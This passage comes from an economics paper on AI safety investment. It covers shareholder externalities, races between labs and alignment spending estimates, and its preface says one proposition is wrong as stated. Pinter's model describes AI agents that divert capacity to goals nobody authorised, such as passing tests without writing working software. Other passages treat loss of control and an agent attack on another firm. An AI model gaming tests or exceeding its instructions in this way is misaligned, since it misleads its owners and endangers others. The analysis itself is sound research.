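where G is the value investors put on the share's dividends after a take-off they survive. Extinction, which has probability p·d, adds nothing to the price of any share, since there are no dividends and nobody to spend them. AI companies have a higher G than other companies, because their shares pay well just when AI is taking other people's incomes, and this makes them a kind of insurance. A higher d gives less weight to the only outcome in which that insurance is useful, so the price difference between AI shares and other shares narrows. Extinction risk does therefore affect AI shares somewhat, but it affects those of careful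 and careless labs alike.

AI agents wrote all of this paper except the preface. There, Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, warns that another of the paper's propositions is wrong as stated. The result about extinction follows directly from the formula, so a reader can check it without trusting the rest of the paper.

### Each buyer takes the danger as given

Shareholders would also die in such a catastrophe, so one might expect them to pay for their own safety. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules (Jones 2025, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*). At that value, cutting someone's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10,000 to them.

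Suppose a million people each own $1.5 million of the lab's shares, and a catastrophe could kill them all. A $5 billion programme would cut that risk by 0.1 percentage points. Each shareholder pays $5,000 and gets $10,000 worth of safety, so all of them should welcome the programme. But it adds at most $1,500 to the value of each holding. Someone who buys the shares next week will be just as safe if she buys a bond instead, so she won't pay extra for the safety. She will offer at least $3,500 less for the holding, so the lab's market value will fall by at least $3.5 billion.

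The shareholder optimum depends only on the value of the shares, so it excludes even the benefit to the shareholders' own lives. Shareholders could still vote for the programme, but a manager who follows the share price will reject it.

An investor deciding whether to help fund a lab's next data centre is in the same position as the buyer. Her money makes almost no difference to the danger, which she faces whether or not she invests. She will consider how badly a catastrophe would hurt her investment, but she has no financial reason to consider how much her investment raises the chance of one.

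### Pinter's model of a common loss

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, builds this behaviour into a model of a whole economy. Gabor Pinter works at the Bank for International Settlements, but the views in the paper are his own. Investors in his model know the AI systems' objectives, foresee the systems' behaviour and correctly price their own exposure to disaster. The model has no hidden cuts or impatient managers, so it isolates the part of the problem that better information cannot solve.

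The firms in the model use AI and do not develop it. Each owns some computing capacity, A, and hands it to an AI agent, a system that acts on its own. The agent uses an amount a for the work its owner wants and diverts the rest, b, to something the owner never authorised. It might, for instance, spend its time passing a performance test without writing software that works. The agent chooses b to maximise

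m·Π(a) + f(b)

Here Π(a) is the firm's profit, f(b) is the agent's reward from diversion, and m is the fraction of profits people can expect to keep. The owner knows what the agent wants but cannot directly control how it uses the capacity.

Diversion at one firm endangers all of them. When total diversion is X, a common loss occurs with probability

q = 1 − e^(−λX)

where λ measures how dangerous diversion is. The loss destroys the same fraction of every firm's output. As an example of agents harming other firms, Pinter cites the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

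Market prices partly restrain the agents. When agents divert more of their capacity from useful work, firms have less of that work to combine with human labour, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable, which gives agents a reason to return to it, since they care partly about profit. A higher chance of a common loss weakens this restraint because it lowers the profit agents expect from useful work but doesn't affect their test scores. In one of Pinter's examples, the same economy can settle with agents diverting about 3% or about 87% of their capacity, depending on what they expect other agents to do.

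Before any of this happens, owners decide how much capacity to buy. Each owner foresees what her own agent will do but treats wages and the probability q as fixed, because a single firm hardly affects either. When all firms buy more capacity, however, both change. Pinter divides the resulting difference between the social and private value of capacity into three terms:

- **Price term:** wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable, so agents divert more of the new capacity than each owner expected.
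- **Incentive term:** the extra diversion makes a common loss more likely, which gives agents another reason to divert.
- **Direct-risk term:** people are more likely to suffer the loss itself.

Pinter proves that all three terms are negative if agents divert some capacity and the feedback is not too strong, meaning that one more unit of diversion leads, through higher risk, to at most one further unit. Firms then buy too much AI capacity. In his illustration they buy one unit, although the best amount would be 0.86 units, and the last bit of capacity costs 0.200 on his welfare scale but is worth only 0.141 to society.

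Pricing the disaster correctly does not discourage investors from investing. In the model, they can trade claims that pay only if the loss occurs, so they know what a dollar would be worth in that event. Suppose the loss would halve every firm's dividends. It would also halve everyone's consumption, and with the preferences Pinter assumes, each remaining dollar would be worth twice as much. The two effects cancel, so the value investors put on a given stream of dividends does not depend on the size or probability of the loss. The exact cancellation depends on these preferences, but Pinter finds that firms also overinvest under a wider family of preferences.

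### What Pinter assumes and what he shows

Pinter assumes that diversion makes a shared loss more likely and that no investor is large enough to consider her own effect on it. Given these assumptions, he shows that neither full information nor market prices would make private choices match what is best for society. Because he assumes the externality, his model is not evidence that real AI agents endanger the economy.

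The price term is the part of the mismatch that doesn't depend on danger, since it remains even if a common loss is impossible. It disappears if firms hire their workers before the agents allocate capacity. The incentive and direct-risk terms, which are the ones that matter for alignment, remain even then.

The assumption that a firm ignores its own effect on AI risk is more realistic for an ordinary firm using AI than for a frontier lab. A lab that created a tenth of the world's AI risk would surely know it, but its owners would still count only the part of the damage that lowered the value of their shares.

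The result closest to alignment spending concerns what Pinter calls verification, where owners can pay for checks, such as hidden tests, that reduce the agent's reward from diversion. When all firms check more, useful work expands and wages rise, which removes some of the profit each owner expected from checking. If there were no common loss, owners would buy slightly too many checks. With a common loss, they buy too few if the reduction in risk outweighs the effect on wages, and too many if the wage effect is larger.

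Under Pinter's conditions, moving a little money from capacity to checks always makes people better off. Better control makes up for the smaller capacity, so useful output holds steady at first while diversion falls. That lowers the risk of a common loss, which encourages agents to do more useful work. His model therefore supports devoting a larger share of AI spending to safety more strongly than it supports spending more on safety while everything else stays the same.

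The finding that firms buy too much capacity can reverse in an economy with two sectors. Suppose one sector makes software and the other makes devices that need it. If device makers buy more AI capacity, they produce more devices, so software becomes scarce and its price rises. Agents at software firms then find useful work more rewarding and divert less, which can outweigh any extra diversion among device makers. In Pinter's numerical example, agents divert 61% of capacity in one sector and 0.25% in the other. Adding capacity in the low-diversion sector reduces total diversion and raises welfare, so firms there invest too little, while firms in the high-diversion sector still invest too much. A small charge on capacity would therefore help in the high-diversion sector but do harm in the other.

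About 94% of the gain from expanding the well-behaved sector comes from the price term, and very little comes from lower risk. Expanding that sector raised welfare in 25 of the 27 combinations of agents' rewards that Pinter tried, but reduced diversion in only 14. The reversal disappears if buyers can easily replace one product with the other. But moving money from capacity to checks raises welfare even in a sector with too little capacity, so the finding about safety spending is more robust than the finding about overinvestment.

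Pinter has no data on the size of these effects, so he asked four AI models for plausible values and collected twelve sets of answers. Their central values imply a 0.1% to 1.3% chance each year of an event that destroys at least 5% of output, with little feedback from the risk to the agents' behaviour. Asking AI models how often AI agents misbehave is a weak method, and Pinter calls the exercise exploratory.

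### How much would society pay?

Jones, an economist at Stanford, estimates the public value of reducing AI risk, which is the other side of the externality gap. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger is ten to twenty years away, people could reasonably give up 5–10% of their income each year to remove it. Spending might remove only part of the risk, so Jones builds a model that accounts for this.

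A single person stands for the whole population and divides her income between consumption and reducing the risk. Extinction can happen only once, at the end of a period of about ten years. If s is the share of income that she should spend on reducing the risk, then

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption, and $10 million comes to about 180 years. With a risk of 1% and a cautious value of 0.01 for effectiveness, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so the person should spend about 1.8% of her income.

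In the full model, the effect of further spending depends on how much people already spend. Jones's baseline is a 1% risk of extinction over the decade, half of which spending could remove. He assumes that spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year. The table shows how this percentage changes when he alters one assumption at a time.

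| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Money could remove a fifth of the risk instead of half | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP would eliminate 20% of the removable risk instead of 50% | 7.2% |
| The danger is 20 years away instead of 10 | 10.2% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from ranges he considered plausible, including risks from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%.

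Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar buys too little safety. Jones's approximate test multiplies the share of a year's GDP that people would pay to eliminate the removable risk by a measure of how well spending works over the decade. If the product is below 1, they should spend nothing. In the baseline, people would pay about 60% and the measure is 5, so the product is 3. It would fall to 0.3 if the risk were 0.1%, or to 0.6 if spending were five times less effective. Someone can therefore accept that the danger is real and still conclude that spending should be zero, because she thinks money does little to reduce it. The 33.1% figure comes from the ranges that Jones chose, so it is not the probability that spending nothing is right.

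Jones's estimates cover all of society's efforts to reduce the risk, including work by governments, so they are not targets for the labs' alignment budgets. Still, 1% of American GDP is close to $300 billion a year, and most of his runs produce higher figures even though they give no weight to future generations. The person in his model bears both the cost and the benefit of safety, so her choice can serve as a social benchmark. Jones does not model the labs' incentives, though he notes in his conclusion that their actions have huge externalities.

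Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach much larger figures in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). In their calculations, society should be willing to give up 87.5% of its consumption every year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They conclude that underinvestment in alignment is "colossal". But the 87.5% figure is the most society should pay to eliminate the risk, and it does not show that any amount of spending would eliminate it. Jones's estimates are a better guide to spending because they account for how effective the spending would be, although he had to guess at its effectiveness.

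Giving weight to later generations widens the gap further. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the politician and economist Andrew Leigh, describes a missing market for survival. People not yet born cannot buy safety from a lab or sue it for putting their existence at risk, however well informed today's investors are.

### Investors who think the risk is close to zero

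Investors who doubt the danger are easy to confuse with investors who face an externality, since both can see a safety programme in full and turn it down. The difference lies in how they value it:

value to shareholders = fall in risk, as investors judge it × loss that shareholders would bear

An externality means that shareholders bear only part of the harm, while disbelief makes them underestimate how much a programme would reduce the risk. The programme that cuts the risk to the $1.5 trillion lab by 0.1 percentage points is worth $1.5 billion to its shareholders. If they think the danger is a hundredth of its true size, they will value the programme at $15 million and refuse to pay even $500 million for it, a third of what it is worth to them. If it cost $5 billion, they would refuse because of the externality, whether or not they believed in the danger.

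Such disbelief widens the myopia gap, as other mispricing can, but giving managers longer horizons would not persuade the shareholders. If the disbelievers are right about the danger, the programme is worth only $15 million to shareholders and about $1 billion to everyone.

Investors' response to convincing evidence of danger can help distinguish disbelief from the externality. Those who had doubted the danger should start to support programmes that pay for themselves. If investors become alarmed and still refuse to fund more protection than the lab's own losses justify, the obstacle is the externality. A second test compares two risks that investors consider equally likely, one that would mainly hurt the lab and one that would mainly hurt outsiders. Investors who fund protection against only the first are responding to who bears the loss. This test works only if they really consider the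 risks equally likely. An investor may pay to stop thieves from copying a model and refuse to pay for checks against its use in weapons only because she finds theft more plausible.

Investors' savings also help show what they expect, because an externality does not give people a reason to save for a future they do not expect to see. As Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) explains, people who expected AI to kill them would rather spend their money now, so borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) likewise starts from the idea that such beliefs should affect even government bonds, which have no direct connection to AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates at 30- to 50-year horizons were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or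 markets were badly underestimating how soon it would arrive. In either case, investors were not expecting an early catastrophe.

This is some evidence for disbelief, but it dates from 2023, and long-term rates also depend on government borrowing, ageing populations and other factors. Expecting AI to make everyone rich should raise rates too, so a rise since then would not prove that investors had become afraid. The test also cannot detect small risks. A 1% chance of extinction over ten years is about 0.1% a year and would add only about 0.1 percentage points to interest rates, too little to distinguish from their ordinary movements. Yet in Jones's baseline, this risk is enough to justify spending 15.8% of GDP. Low rates can therefore rule out widespread belief in imminent doom, but not belief in a risk large enough to justify heavy spending on safety. Share prices are even harder to interpret,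 because *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* notes that it is unclear whether expecting transformative AI would raise or lower them.

Disbelief may also result partly from the externality. Leigh points out that a voter gains almost nothing from studying existential risk, because she has so little influence over it. Similarly, an investor who spent a year establishing that the chance of extinction was 1% and not zero could hardly profit from betting on the catastrophe, because nobody would be there to pay her. She has much more to gain from studying next year's revenue. Owners would have a better reason to find out how likely the harm was if they had to pay for more of it.

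## How competition between labs adds to the externality

A lab's owners may be willing to give up money to reduce the danger, yet still refuse to slow down because a rival could take their customers and create the same danger. Suppose two labs are each about to release a model with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, which makes the combined risk just under 4%. If one lab spent six more months on tests, it would halve its own risk and lower the combined risk to about 3%, but it would lose $20 billion as customers moved to the rival. If the rival then hurried to make the most of its lead and its own risk rose to 3%, the combined risk would return to just under 4%, and the careful lab's owners would have given up $20 billion without making a catastrophe less likely.

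Competition lowers the amount of alignment investment that is best for a lab's shareholders, even if they are patient and well informed, because a lab that delays also loses customers to rivals. This widens the gap between what is best for shareholders and what is best for society. Part of the external harm falls on other labs' shareholders, who lose business when one lab gets ahead. An investor with equal stakes in every lab would gain little when one took customers from another, so she might want them all to slow down together even if she cared nothing about outsiders, whereas an investor in only one lab would not have this reason to want a slowdown.

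### Speed against safety

Much of the research on AI races goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, developers decide how much safety to give up for speed, and the reward for finishing first gives them an incentive to give up more.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also account for the number of firms and the resources each one has. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm in the model divides its limited resources, such as computing power, between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises the firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe ("doom" in the model) but delays its arrival.

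If the industry's total resources stay the same but more firms share them, each firm puts a larger fraction of its resources into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. One explanation is that, if only the winner's precautions matter, a firm's safety work is less likely to count when it has more rivals. The chance is one in two with one equal rival and one in ten with nine. But a little more speed could take the win from any of the nine.

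Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical number of firms, the expected value of achieving AGI turns negative, but firms race anyway. Suppose a safe win is worth $2 trillion to the winner and doom costs every firm $1 trillion, whoever causes it. With few firms and a 20% risk of doom, a firm that achieves AGI can expect to gain $1.4 trillion. With many firms and an 80% risk, it can expect to lose $400 billion, but a firm that lets a rival win can expect to lose $800 billion. As Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), firms suffer the catastrophe whether or not they take part, so they may as well take part and hope to win.

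Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk of doom depends on the number of firms. Below the critical number, extra resources can reduce the risk, because firms can increase safety as well as speed, but above it they increase the risk. A limit on computing power could therefore make a crowded industry safer but a concentrated one more dangerous. Dziuda suggests combining a limit on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

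A firm can also make the race safer by committing to caution, because rivals who believe the commitment should slow down too. A cautious government project could have a similar effect on private firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that these policies improve welfare only in some circumstances. Which ones would help today depends partly on whether the industry is above or below the critical number, and nobody has measured where it stands.

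### Deploying at an expected loss

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies the last stage of a race, when two players must decide whether to deploy AGI. Tan mainly has the United States and China in mind, but the argument also applies to labs. The player who deploys first, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability π the system works as intended and is worth V, of which the other player, the follower, receives a share S. Otherwise the system causes a catastrophe that costs each player D. Their expected payoffs are

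leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

Both lose D in a catastrophe, so the loss disappears when one payoff is subtracted from the other:

leader − follower = (1 − 2S)πV − I

The advantage of going first therefore does not depend on the size of the catastrophe. Suppose deployment costs $50 billion and has an 80% chance of winning the leader a $200 billion prize, with no share for the follower, and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the catastrophe would cost each firm $1 trillion, the leader expects to lose $90 billion and the follower $200 billion. If it would cost each firm $2 trillion, the expected losses are $290 billion and $400 billion. Going first is $110 billion better in both cases.

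The next table shows how large the prize must be in this example before deployment makes sense by three different standards.

| Standard for deploying | Catastrophe costs each firm $1 trillion | Catastrophe costs each firm $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Going first beats letting the rival go first | $62.5 billion | $62.5 billion |
| The firm that deploys expects a profit | $312.5 billion | $562.5 billion |
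| The two firms together expect a profit | $562.5 billion | $1,062.5 billion |

Tan calls the range between the top two rows the suicide region, where a firm deploys even though it expects to lose money by deploying. A worse catastrophe enlarges this region because it raises the prize needed to justify deployment but not the prize at which firms deploy.

For the same reason, Tan doubts that a smaller disaster would stop the race. Such a disaster might convince both firms that D is larger than they had thought, but D does not affect who wants to go first. The disaster could still slow them a little by making them less confident of success, because a lower π reduces the advantage of leading. In the example, lowering π from 80% to 50% raises the smallest prize for which firms deploy from $62.5 billion to $100 billion.

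A smaller disaster could even speed up the race if each firm thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Suppose a firm believes its system has an 80% chance of success and its rival's has a 70% chance. Going first then appears to cut the risk of a $1 trillion loss by ten percentage points, which is worth $100 billion to the firm. Tan calls this benefit the saviour premium, and it grows with the size of the loss, D. Here it exceeds the $50 billion cost of deployment, so the firm would go first even if the prize were worthless.

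Tan also calculates how much the leader would have to pay for a catastrophe to make it wait as long as the two firms together would want. The payment is 2D, the total loss to both firms, on top of the D that the leader suffers anyway. It must include the leader's own loss as well as the rival's because the leader would suffer that loss even if the rival deployed instead, so the loss no longer deters it. In the example, the payment would be $2 trillion, more than almost any firm could make. Sharing the prize would also work, but the follower would need a guaranteed 44% of it.

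These results depend on Tan comparing only two options, deploying now and letting the rival deploy now, and leaving out the possibility that neither firm deploys. In the example, the leader expects to lose $90 billion, so both firms would be better off if neither deployed. Tan justifies the omission by assuming that the race is already under way and that each side takes the other's acceleration for granted, but whether labs must take it for granted is the main point in dispute.

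### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, each lab does better by racing no matter what the other does. A promise to slow down is then worthless without enforcement, because each lab would break it even if it trusted the other to keep it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says the case for racing relies on this model, and disputes that the model fits. It argues that racing may bring smaller benefits than its supporters expect and makes rivals more likely to race.

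The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes a related objection. A lab that builds dangerous AI risks its own survival, so it may prefer to stop if it can be sure that its rival will stop too. Whether it does depends on four quantities. Let W be what a lab gains by winning safely, L what it loses if its rival wins safely, D what it loses in a catastrophe and p the probability that the winner's AI causes one. If both labs build, each has an even chance of winning. One lab's expected payoffs are then

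| | Rival stops | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab stops** | 0 | −(1 − p)L − pD |
| **Lab builds** | (1 − p)W − pD | (1 − p)(W − L)/2 − pD |

If the rival builds, the lab should build too. The term pD appears in both payoffs and cancels, which is Tan's result in a simpler form. If the rival stops, however, the lab can avoid the catastrophe by stopping as well, and it gains from building only if (1 − p)W is larger than pD. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when

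p < W/(W + D)

When p is higher, each lab prefers to stop if the other stops and to build if the other builds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. An agreement to stop is stable as long as each lab trusts the other to keep it. If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt when p is above 50%. That threshold falls to 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

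Both sides can therefore be right, depending on whose gains and losses they count. The shareholders of a lab worth $1.5 trillion can lose no more than that. If they would gain $3 trillion by winning, they are in a prisoner's dilemma unless a catastrophe is more than 67% likely. In a catastrophe, the people who run the lab would also lose their lives and their families, which they may consider far more than nine times as bad as winning would be good. If so, they would be in a stag hunt at the surveyed researchers' median risk of 10%. So a lab's executives might sincerely want a joint pause even if its investors, however well informed, had a financial reason to break it.

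Formal models that vary the size of the risk show a similar division. In a 2025 report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, an American research organisation, start from a prisoner's dilemma. By Tan's account, they find that restraint becomes stable when the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that they model the period before a race begins, when the players can still decide whether to enter.

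*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that decide when to stop developing a technology. A firm that stops keeps earning from what it has already built, though it earns less if its rival continues, and the danger ends only when both have stopped. Suppose one more month of development would permanently raise a firm's profits by 2% but carry a 1% risk of a disaster that wipes out those profits. The firm continues even if its rival has stopped. If the risk is 3%, the firm would rather stop, provided its rival does too.

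Competing firms may fail to stop before disaster strikes, even if both are patient. When each can see at once that the other has stopped, the fear of disaster limits how far they go. If the news arrives late, each would rather stop second, and if it arrives very late, both may continue until disaster strikes. Doubts about the rival have a similar effect, since firms that trust each other's good sense too little never stop. Faster detection does not always help, because a firm that will soon learn what its rival has done has more reason to wait until it knows.

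In a stag hunt, the main obstacle is verification, because each lab needs to know that the others have slowed down. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab that knew the others had slowed down would speed up, so an agreement also needs penalties.

### How much the race adds

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate the effect of the race between labs from that of the ordinary externality. In the model, three labs each decide how much of their computing power to put into research on more capable systems. Faster research brings them sooner to AI that surpasses human experts in every field, but gives them less time to learn how to make it safe. Gan asks how much one more month of delay must improve the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for a lab to accept the delay.

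Labs that chose a common pace to maximise their joint value would accept the month if it improved that chance by 0.25%, for instance from 50% to 50.125%. This just makes up for receiving their money a month later. A lab in the race demands an improvement of about 8.3%, which has three parts:

| Reason for demanding more | Contribution per month of delay |
|---|---|
| The lab receives its money later | 0.25% |
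| It counts only a third of the danger it creates | 0.50% |
| It becomes less likely to win the market | 7.5% |

In Gan's main case, the three racing labs finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set their pace, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6%. If speed no longer helped a lab win the market, but each lab still counted only a third of the danger it created, the chance would be 12%. If each lab counted all the danger it created but still competed for the market, the chance would be 33%. The two forces multiply each other, because a lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives three times as much relative weight to what it gains from speed. Gan averages over the order in which the two forces are removed, and attributes 65% of the extra risk to competition and the rest to the externality.

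That division depends heavily on the assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest accounts for only 44% of the extra risk. If that chance is below about 12%, no strength of competition can make labs race at the assumed speed. Gan set the contest's strength to whatever makes labs in the model put half of their computing power into research, rather than measuring it.

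More safety research alone doesn't solve the problem in this model. When every lab raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%. The labs respond to the lower danger by going faster, which offsets part of the gain. If they made the same safety effort under a common rule on pace, the chance would be about 4%. Delay is also part of alignment spending, so a lab could raise its safety budget but lose some of the benefit by delaying less.

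### What the labs say about slowing down

Several lab leaders describe a constraint much like the one in these models. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join. He answered, "I think so." Fudenberg and Koh report that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

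A month later, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed outside evaluators inside the labs, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other labs. The newspaper Yeni Şafak reported in *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026) that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match that commitment.

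Later that month, six companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside audits. The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on the speed of AI development. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race, although its audits could reduce the danger by improving safety work.

These statements are weak evidence that competition is what keeps the labs from slowing down. A lab in a stag hunt would say it wanted to slow down together with its rivals, but so would a lab in a prisoner's dilemma, which also prefers a joint pause to a joint race. Hassabis's answer comes closer to distinguishing the two games, since the question supposed that everyone else would pause. But supporting a pause is easier than keeping to one when a rival has paused, and a lab that simply wanted to win could give the same answer without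 committing to anything.

Firms' calls for regulation may also be self-interested. Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School of Public Policy that firms may support common rules because these relieve the pressure on them to give up safety to keep up with competitors. Their account of that pressure could still be true.

Sincere belief can also work as self-justification. Tan points out that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, who founded the rival lab xAI, have each defended joining the race by saying that their own company would handle the technology more responsibly. They cannot all be right, but if each acts on the saviour premium, all of them speed up, and those who most fear a catastrophe may speed up the most.

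The labs' conduct is better evidence than their words, because actions can put them at a disadvantage. In Amodei's proposal, Anthropic acted alone on the step that need not weaken its competitive position much, and left the pace of progress to joint action. The race models predict this, but a lab that preferred gestures requiring little sacrifice would have done the same. A stronger test would come if Anthropic gained a significant lead and its safeguards fell short. If it still did not pause, competition would be a poor explanation for that choice. OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026, so competition does not prevent every delay by a single lab.

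A lab that slows down alone can still reduce the risk. In Gan's main case, when one of the three labs slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, its rivals slow somewhat in response, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. A lab with altruistic owners might find this well worth doing, unless it expected its rivals to speed up, as they do in versions of the model where winning the market is worth less compared with what every surviving lab keeps.

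### Telling race pressure from investor pressure

It is hard to tell from speed alone whether a lab is skipping tests to release a model before its rival or to impress investors, as Gan's model illustrates. Gan assumed that labs discount the future at only 3% a year and attributed the rest of their haste to competition. But by Gan's formula, labs would move just as fast without any advantage over rivals to gain if their managers discounted the future at 2.75% a month, or nearly 40% a year. That is close to the 37.5% hurdle rate of a manager in Stein's model who sells a fifth of her shares, even when investors ignore current earnings.

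Investors can also pass the pressure of the race on to managers. If investors judge a lab by its market share, losing customers to a rival lowers the price at which the lab can sell new stock. Managers who need to raise money soon will then respond to the rival faster than the long-run value of those customers justifies. The excess response belongs to the myopia gap, and the rest belongs to the externality gap.

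Secrecy helps distinguish short-termism from race pressure. In Stein's signal-jamming model, managers make cuts that investors cannot see, but a lab under race pressure has no need to hide its decision from its shareholders, since they may agree with it. Anthropic publicly weakened its pledge to pause and cited competition as the condition, which fits race pressure better than signal-jamming. But public policies are only a small part of what labs do, and hidden cuts would not show up in them.

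Timing may also help distinguish investor pressure from race pressure. Investor pressure should be strongest shortly before a lab reports its financial results or sells shares, even if no rival is close, while race pressure should peak when a rival is about to release a competing model, even if the lab has plenty of cash and its founders control it. A binding rule that slowed every lab equally would provide the clearest evidence. Under such a rule, a lab with patient managers would have little reason to skip safety tests that benefited its shareholders, but one with impatient managers would keep skipping the tests that investors could not see.

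## Which safety work investors do pay for

Some alignment work makes money for the lab that does it. Businesses pay for models that follow instructions, and they may leave if a model deletes their files or promises their customers refunds the business doesn't offer. Accidents can also lead to lawsuits and stricter regulation. The lab's shareholders bear these losses, so patient, well-informed shareholders would pay to prevent them even if they cared about nobody else.

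When Anthropic filed to go public in mid-2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* attributed the company's lead over OpenAI and xAI largely to its early focus on business customers. These customers have a lot to lose from an unreliable model, so their choice of Anthropic suggests that reliability sells. The evidence is weak, because they may have chosen Anthropic for other reasons, such as how well its models write code.

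Commercially useful safety work can also protect outsiders. Suppose a lab can monitor its AI agents for signs that they are exceeding their instructions. A basic system costs $300 million, saves the lab $400 million in repairs and lost customers, and prevents $5 billion of expected harm to outsiders. The lab would build it for the savings alone. A fuller system that also catches rare misconduct would cost another $200 million, save the lab another $50 million, and prevent another $3 billion of harm. Shareholders would refuse to pay for the upgrade because the lab would lose $150 million on it. The externality therefore causes underinvestment only in the upgrade.

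This is the strongest argument against blaming externalities for the whole shortfall. If making a model useful to customers also makes it safe for everyone else, most of the protection society needs will resemble the basic system, and any failure to build that protection must have another cause, such as myopia. But customers pay to remove faults they notice. A model can behave well in everyday use and still be dangerous in situations that almost never arise, and customers have little reason to pay for work on those.

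### Who gains, and how soon

Short-termism can plausibly explain underinvestment only in work that benefits the lab itself and that managers can cut without suffering for it soon. The next table applies this test to several kinds of alignment work. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes and the operators cannot stop them.

| Work | Who gains most | When the lab gains | Likely cause of a shortfall |
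|---|---|---|---|
| Making models follow instructions | Paying customers | Within months | Little reason for myopia |
| Finding faults that would surface in later products | The lab and its customers | After a year or more | Myopia |
| Stopping thieves from copying a model | The lab, and the thieves' possible victims | When someone attempts a theft | Both |
| Blocking help with weapons and cyberattacks | Strangers | Through lawsuits and regulation, if at all | Mostly the externality |
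| Preventing loss of control | Everyone | Rarely, and only as one beneficiary among billions | Mostly the externality |

Even a manager who cares only about this quarter has a reason to make models follow instructions, because unhappy customers will cancel right away. Short-termism best explains underinvestment when a fault will cost the lab money in two years and investors cannot see whether anyone is looking for it.

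The threat of regulation gives labs a weaker incentive to invest in safety than it may appear to, because new rules usually apply to the whole industry. If an accident at a lab with a third of the market leads to rules that cost the industry $30 billion, that lab bears only about $10 billion. Its rivals bear the rest, so even this commercial loss is partly an externality.

### Ordinary errors in the supply chain

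*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines the commercial incentives at the top of the table. In the paper's model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. Tsoy's example is travel agencies that use the language model as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

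The provider first decides how much data to collect for safety training. It then negotiates a fee with each agency, after which the agencies can add safety training of their own and compete for customers. An agency's cost per unit of sales is

c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the provider's safety data, k is the travel agency's own, and b is the cost of the errors that more training could remove. A higher β means errors fall faster as data accumulates. The exponent ρ is between zero and one because the provider's general data is less useful to the agency than its own records.

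Competition makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer errors has lower costs, so it can expand and take business from its rivals. It counts the whole of this gain, although much of it is the rivals' loss. With m firms whose products have similarity γ (from zero for unrelated products to one for identical ones), a small cut in one agency's costs raises its own profit by this multiple of the rise in industry profit:

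(2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ)

With five agencies and γ at 0.5, the multiple is 2.33. If β is 1, each agency has about 53% more safety data than is best for the industry. Travellers gain from lower prices, so this may not be too much for society. Once Tsoy counts their gain, the agencies have about 3% too little data, or about 9% too much if γ is 0.8.

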